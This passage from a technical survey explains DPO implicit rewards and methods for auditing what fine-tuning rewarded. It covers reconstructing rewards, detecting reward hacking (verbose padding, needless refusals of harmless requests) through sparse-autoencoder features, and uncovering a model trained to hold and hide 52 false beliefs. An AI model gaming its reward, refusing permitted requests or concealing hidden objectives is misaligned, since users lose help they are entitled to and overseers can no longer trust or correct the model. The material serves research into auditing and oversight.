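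| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Explicit | 68.0% | 46.6% |

The implicit rewards of both DPO models were only slightly better than a score that ignores the prompt. The strongest reward models of any type tested reached about 70% on pairs and 49% when picking the best of four, so the task is hard for all of them.

The gap of almost 13 points between the Tulu DPO model and Skywork's model doesn't measure the effect of using a log ratio. Both models have 8 billion parameters and derive from Llama 3.1, but different teams trained them on different data. Skywork's model was built only to score responses, whereas the DPO model is a chatbot whose implicit reward is a by-product. Tulu's explicit reward model is a closer comparison, and it scores about seven points higher than the DPO model, though the two may also differ in training data and settings.

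Response length may also have made the implicit rewards less accurate. Zhou and Li sum the log ratios of all tokens without correcting for length, and the responses average 528 tokens in the tersest style and 1,117 in the most verbose. Small errors per token can therefore add up to more than a real difference in how well two responses suit the prompt.

### Labeling data with DPO's own rewards

Despite these weaknesses, the implicit reward is easy to use for labeling new data, because a developer who has trained a model with DPO already has both models needed to compute it.

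Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use the implicit reward to continue training without new human judgments. The DPO-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards form a preference pair. Another round of DPO trains on these pairs, with the current model as the new reference, and the process can repeat.

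The first labels strongly favored long answers, with winning responses averaging 1,031 characters more than losing ones. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for each character, chosen so that winners and losers have about the same average length. In one case, a penalty of 0.023 per character left the winners 21 characters shorter on average. They also mix in some of the original human comparisons because the implicit reward is imperfect. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected score rose by 8.0 points for a model based on Mistral and by 9.4 for one based on Llama 3.

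Later rounds don't add information about what people prefer, because their labels come from a reward the model learned in the first round. Much of the gain probably comes from optimizing that reward more strongly, as in other repeated rounds with a moving reference, and from doing so on the model's own responses, which the original comparisons didn't cover.

Lin and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label in repeated rounds of DPO. They started from a 2-billion-parameter model that scored 10.1 on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised the score to 13.9 with labels from an explicit reward model and to 11.1 with labels from the implicit reward. Chen and colleagues, however, report that their method is competitive with explicit reward models trained on the same original comparisons. The results may differ partly because Chen and colleagues took their prompts from the original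 preference data, while Lin and colleagues used prompts from another source, and implicit rewards are weakest on unfamiliar data. The length penalty may also have helped Chen and colleagues' method.

### Ratios between other pairs of models

A log ratio can be computed from two models even if neither was trained with DPO. In *Dr. SoW*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) divide the probability of a response under a stronger model by its probability under a weaker model of the same family. They tested 221 pairs of models based on Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, and measured each model's strength by its score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The larger the difference in strength, the more accurate the log ratio was on RewardBench. When the two models were about equally strong, its accuracy was close to chance.

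When the weaker model had no preference training, nearly any preference-tuned model worked as the stronger one, regardless of the tuning method. Xu and colleagues also tried models from successive rounds of DPO, where each round used the previous round's model as its reference. The log ratio to the base model gave more accurate scores than the log ratio to the previous round's model. They conclude that DPO's implicit reward is not the best choice in practice, but the result is consistent with the formula, since the ratio to the previous round's model leaves out the rewards from earlier rounds.

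Xu and colleagues also used these ratios to label 32 responses per prompt from a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion parameters, then trained that model on the labeled responses with SimPO. In the table, neither the base model nor the supervised model has had preference training.

| Source of labels | Accuracy on RewardBench | AlpacaEval 2 after training | ArenaHard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
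| None, starting model | | 22.9 | 22.3 |
| Supervised model over base model | 67.0% | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| DPO model over supervised model | 77.2% | 39.9 | 34.6 |
| DPO model over supervised model, with added instructions | 82.6% | 40.7 | 37.4 |
| ArmoRM, an explicit reward model | 90.4% | 55.2 | 30.6 |

The pair with no preference training scored well above chance on RewardBench, but its labels barely improved the model trained on them. When both models in the pair were given instructions on what matters in each kind of request, such as safety or correct reasoning, before scoring a response, their labels raised the two benchmark scores to 27.5 and 30.4.

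On RewardBench, the ratio of the DPO model to the supervised model scored 82.6% with the instructions, beating the best explicit reward model based on Mistral 7B, which scored 80.4%. It did not beat that model without the instructions. The gain from the instructions may be smaller on other data, because RewardBench's categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) are much like those the instructions cover.

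### Choosing which comparisons to train on

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use the implicit reward to select existing comparisons for training. They take a model already trained with DPO, compute the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one for every pair, and keep the pairs with the smallest gaps. Training a different model on the selected 10% of the data did better than training on all of it in more than 67.5% of cases. The tests covered four data sets and included both DPO and explicit reward models.

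Qi and colleagues reason that pairs with small gaps are the hardest and so have the largest gradients. This is true for the model that computes the gaps, but a new DPO run starts by weighting every pair equally. The argument applies to the new model only if the same pairs later have small gaps under that model too.

The method also ranks pairs by the signed gap, so it first selects pairs where the implicit reward most strongly favors the rejected response. Some of these may be hard cases that the scoring model gets wrong, and others may be labeling errors by people or models. The implicit reward alone can't separate the two.

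## Recovering the objective of a finished model

A developer who labels data with an implicit reward knows the reference model and β used in fine-tuning. An outside auditor usually has only the finished model, and perhaps an earlier version, and wants to know what the fine-tuning rewarded.

The auditor first chooses a reference model, ideally the one the developer penalized drift from. For each prompt, the auditor samples responses from both models, since sampling only the tuned model would miss behavior that training suppressed. The auditor then computes each response's log-probability under both models and subtracts the reference model's value from the tuned model's. Each prompt has its own unknown constant, so the auditor compares only responses to the same prompt. The auditor also treats the scale as unknown because it depends on β.

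Scores aren't comparable between prompts, but the auditor can average the gaps between responses to the same prompt over hundreds of prompts. To test whether training rewarded everyday examples, for instance, the auditor can compare C, the explanation with an example, with B. C's log ratio is one nat higher both for the blue-sky question and for the one about red leaves. The ratio of two gaps doesn't depend on β. If adding an example raises the log ratio by one nat and correcting an error raises it by three, training rewarded the correction three times as much, provided that training came close to its optimum.

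### Learning a reward from samples alone

Sometimes an auditor can generate text from both models but can't see their probabilities. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case called *contrastive inverse reinforcement learning*. The method trains a separate network to distinguish one response by the tuned model from four responses by the reference model to the same prompt.

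Bayes' rule shows what the network learns. If y_i is the tuned model's response, the probability of drawing the whole set is π(y_i|x) times the reference probabilities of the others. This equals the ratio π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x) times the reference probabilities of all the responses, including y_i. The second factor is the same for every i, so it cancels:

P(y_i came from the tuned model) = [π(y_i|x)/π_ref(y_i|x)] / Σ_j [π(y_j|x)/π_ref(y_j|x)].

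At the optimum, each ratio is exp(r/β)/Z, so the partition function Z cancels. The network's score then equals r/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

In the blue-sky example, suppose an auditor gets an A from one model and a C from the other. The probability that C came from the tuned model and A from the reference model is proportional to 0.211 × 0.70 = 0.148, and the probability of the reverse is proportional to 0.400 × 0.05 = 0.020. The odds are 7.4 to 1 that C came from the tuned model, and the log of those odds is 2, the original reward gap. The auditor doesn't need to know any of these probabilities, because a network that learns to guess correctly which model produced which output has to learn the odds.

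Beigi and colleagues derive the result for a tuned model at its optimum. However, a perfect classifier would learn the log-probability ratio of any two models, whether or not training maximized a fixed reward.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on known rewards by tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with five existing reward models and comparing each reconstructed reward with the real one. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Only one reached 0.89, although the paper's introduction reports at least 0.89 for all five. The reconstructed and real rewards ranked two responses in the same order 84–88% of the time. In a separate test, the correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of responses to 0.89 with 50,000, and did not improve with more data.

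They also trained new models on the reconstructed reward to see whether these would behave like the original tuned model. The table compares this method with imitating the tuned model's responses and with DPO on pairs that treat the tuned model's response as preferred to the reference model's.

| Model | KL divergence from the tuned model | True reward | Wins against the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
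| Reference model | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Reconstructed reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Tuned model itself | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

The new model, trained on the reconstructed reward, achieved 94% of the original model's gain in true reward. Beigi and colleagues consider its remaining divergence from the original small, but the untuned reference model was only about twice as far away.

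### Finding the part of the reward that a model exploited

DPO came slightly closer to the tuned model, but it produces another language model, whose reward depends on the probabilities of individual words. A separate reward network is easier to analyze because its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its last hidden representation. Beigi and colleagues use a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to express those numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature then adds or subtracts a definite amount of reward.

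They next collect examples of *reward hacking*, in which a response earns a high reward without being good. They flag a feature if it raises the reward of these responses and contributes over two standard deviations more than usual. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they flagged 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

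The combined contribution of the flagged features also identified hacked responses. The table shows the chance that each score ranks a random hacked response above a random normal one.

| Type of hacking | Reward used in training | Simple rule, such as length | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a synthetic reward | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Overlong answers | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Needless refusals | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

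Retraining with a reward that penalized the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. In the synthetic test, this retraining narrowed the gap between the training reward and the true reward from 1.86 to 0.41. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 reduced refusals of harmless requests only to 18.2% and the reward gap only to 1.42.

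The reconstruction alone can't identify the hacking, because training rewarded padding as well as good answers, and the reconstructed reward includes both. Separating them takes about 100 to 500 labeled examples, so the auditor must already know what the hacking looks like. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against unexpected kinds of hacking.

An earlier attempt depended even more on such knowledge. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train two small Pythia models (70 and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text. It paired non-toxic outputs from the tuned models with toxic outputs from the untuned ones, and fitted a linear reward on the untuned model's hidden representations to score the non-toxic output higher. The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or not with 84% accuracy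 for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

Because the pairs were chosen by toxicity, much of the answer was already built into the data. If the developer had also rewarded politeness or brevity, the method could not have reliably detected it from these pairs. The method's loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so the size of a gap reflects the limits on the weights and does not represent odds. The contrastive method at least estimates the log ratio.

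In a simpler test, the 70-million-parameter model completed sentences of the form "The [person or thing] is [adjective]". The recovered reward correctly classified 90% of the non-toxic adjectives, but about a quarter of the adjectives it classified as non-toxic were toxic. Adding toxic examples improved the recovered reward, while adding non-toxic ones made it worse. Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that a few informative bad examples may be more useful than many similar good ones.

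### Words that neither model would write

An auditor who can see the models' probabilities doesn't need a separate network. For one-word answers, the auditor can even score every token in the vocabulary. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, did this with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They found that the plain log ratio gives extreme scores to "junk" tokens that neither model would produce. If one model gives a stray symbol a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ and the other gives it 10⁻⁹, the log ratio is 11.5 nats, far larger than for any sensible answer, though no user would see a difference.

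To find a better measure, they trained Gemma 2, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters, to answer such questions with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then checked whether eight measures ranked those ten words at the top on nine prompts they had left out of training. With prompts formatted as in training, four of the measures put all ten words in the top ten: the log ratio with log-probabilities cut off at −10, the log ratio multiplied by the tuned model's probability, a measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the *mixture-weighted log ratio*,

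½ (π + π_ref) · log(π/π_ref).

The mixture-weighted ratio and the ratio weighted by the tuned model's probability did equally well on prompts that lacked the training format. Christian and colleagues preferred the mixture-weighted ratio because swapping the two models only reverses its sign. The test was fairly easy, since the tuned model answered every new prompt with one of the ten words.

The weighting solves the problem of junk tokens, but the result is no longer a reward. For the question about red leaves, where the reference model already favors the better answers, it gives the following scores with β = 1:

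| Response | Reward | π_ref | π* | Log ratio | Mixture-weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, one line | 0 | 0.05 | 0.008 | −1.775 | −0.052 |
| B, explanation | 1 | 0.25 | 0.115 | −0.775 | −0.142 |
| C, explanation with example | 2 | 0.70 | 0.876 | 0.225 | 0.177 |

The weighted measure puts B below A, although B has the higher reward, because B started with more probability and lost more in total. It measures how much training changed what users see, whereas the plain log ratio measures what training rewarded. An auditor may want both, and can avoid most junk by computing the plain log ratio only for responses that at least one model generated.

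### Reading the change from unrelated text

All of these methods need prompts that bring out the trained behavior. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, instead use text unrelated to that behavior. They run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web pages. At each position, they subtract the models' *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities, and list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. They then count how often each token appears across the 30,000 lists.

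A logit difference is the next token's log-probability ratio plus a constant for that position, so both rank the tokens at a position in the same order. For a model at its optimum, the method therefore finds the next tokens with the highest soft advantage on text that neither model wrote. It works because fine-tuning also changes token scores on unrelated text. For example, a model trained on documents about baking gives "cake" a slightly higher score even in the middle of a page about something else.

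Kocher and colleagues keep the rare tokens that Christian and colleagues down-weight, and rely on repetition to remove the noise. A random fluctuation in a junk token's score may put it on one list but is unlikely to put it on thousands. If the lists were random, any given token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would appear on about 0.1% of them.

The hardest test used an open 70-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. In an earlier contest to uncover such beliefs, some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. On ordinary web text, "AI" appeared on about 60% of the lists of top tokens, "Kotlin" on 15% and "chocolate" on 12.5%. These match, respectively, the general theme of the training, a belief about Kotlin code, and a belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate.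 The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

Different kinds of text revealed different beliefs. On multilingual text, the top tokens included many words for colors, and one of the beliefs was that Spanish answers score higher if they mention a color. On grade-school math problems, they included "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who uses only one kind of text could miss objectives that apply only in other settings.

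A list of tokens indicates the subject of the training but not what it rewarded. The word "Kotlin" doesn't show that the belief was about a penalty for one feature of the language. Kocher and colleagues knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, but an auditor who didn't would have to test guesses by prompting the model. Some tokens come from the form of the training data. One model was trained on false facts about cakes and program comments. A method that groups tokens by where they rise together separated baking words from coding words, but it also produced a third group of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the artificial documents. Diluting the training data with ordinary web text often raised pornographic words, possibly because earlier training had suppressed them.

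The same change is visible inside the network. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) took the difference between the two models' hidden representations at a middle layer on the first five tokens of random text. They translated the average difference into tokens. They also added it to the model's representations as it wrote, which made its text resemble the fine-tuning data. They then tested whether an AI agent could use these results to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With the results and five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

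Reading hidden representations requires the weights of both models, while Diff Mining needs only their logits, though the models must share a tokenizer. The traces inside the network also fade faster. When Minder and colleagues mixed the special documents with an equal amount of ordinary text, their agents no longer identified the objective on average. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining outperformed the hidden-representation method at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part special documents. Minder and colleagues detected little or nothing after broad training on chat data, which is closer to how companies build their products. Success on models with a single planted quirk may therefore be weak evidence of how well these methods work on commercial chatbots.

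### A missing reference, or one from too long ago

Companies don't always release the reference model, the version from just before the last stage of training. One workaround, which *Reward Auditor* uses, is to leave it out of the score. This puts the worst blue-sky answer first and also makes the score highly sensitive to length. Fifty extra tokens with probability 0.5 each lower the log-probability by 35 nats. At β = 0.1 that is 3.5 points of reward, enough to predict a 97% preference for the shorter answer. With the true reference model, most of this difference would cancel.

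This matters for *Reward Auditor* in particular, because it checks how much a reward model's confidence in the preferred response falls after changes such as lengthening, formatting or translating the answers. If a DPO model is scored without its reference model, part of any fall could reflect a change in the text's probability under an ordinary language model rather than a weakness in what the DPO model learned from preference training.

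If several reference models are plausible, an auditor can repeat the analysis with each and rely on the findings that hold for all of them. A related language model is usually a better stand-in than a constant because it accounts for how probable ordinary text is, but any differences between it and the true reference become part of the recovered reward.

The earlier model available for comparison may also be several training stages old. Suppose a developer trains the blue-sky model with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, then uses the result as the reference for a second stage that gives one point to only the one-line answer. With β = 1 in both stages, the probabilities go from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to 0.400, 0.389 and 0.211, and then to 0.645, 0.230 and 0.125. Measured from the original model, the log ratios are −0.08 for the one-line answer (A), −0.08 for the short explanation (B) and 0.92 for the everyday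 example (C). An auditor would conclude that training rewarded everyday examples and rewarded the other two answers equally. Neither stage had that objective, and A and B have equal log ratios only because the second stage cancelled the one-point preference for B over A from the first.

The latest training stage can sometimes be identified even when the reference model predates more than that stage. Minder and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with an earlier reference model, so the difference included general chat training as well as the planted false facts. The traces were weaker, but their agent identified the facts about as well as before. They attribute this to the false-fact training being narrow enough to dominate the broader changes, so an ordinary final stage would probably be harder to isolate.

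### A reward that explains the model but did not train it

A recovered reward can account for a model's behavior even though no developer used it. Christian and colleagues compared Google's Gemma 2 with Meta's Llama 3.2 by asking which reward would turn the first into the second. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the mixture-weighted score was highest for "Freedom", lowest for a formatting symbol and second lowest for "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tried. Google and Meta trained these models separately, so the implicit reward describes a real difference between them but not an actual fine-tuning process.

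A similar mismatch can occur when one model did come from the other. The rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered classified toxic text slightly better than the reward model used to train the language models. This makes them more useful as toxicity detectors but less accurate as records of the training, since a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes as the original.

Beigi and colleagues want an objective that explains how the model changed and lets them locate and remove the harmful parts, and they don't claim that it is the exact training reward. For that purpose, a reward that describes the effects of training may be better than the developer's own reward model. If a run without a penalty stopped early and raised B more than C, as in the earlier example of a single gradient step, the contrastive method would correctly show that training had favored B, even though the developer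 had given C twice the reward.

Training a new model on the recovered reward, as Beigi and colleagues did, shows that the reward can produce similar behavior from the same starting point. Other rewards could produce the same behavior, though, so this doesn't show that the recovered reward is the original one.

The recovered reward may also contain preferences that came from the auditor's own tools. Christian and colleagues found that reward models based on Gemma favored words about relationships, while those based on Llama favored words about individual achievement, even when they learned from the same human comparisons. Closing the gap took about 100,000 comparisons. Beigi and colleagues also start their reward network from a pretrained language model, and they train it on 50,000 sets of responses. Their reconstructions gave similar results with three different pretrained models, which is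 reassuring, but they measured overall correlation, agreement on pairs and the behavior of retrained models, and all three measures could miss a small shift in values. An auditor interested in a model's values could repeat the reconstruction with networks from different families and distrust any preference that changes with the network.
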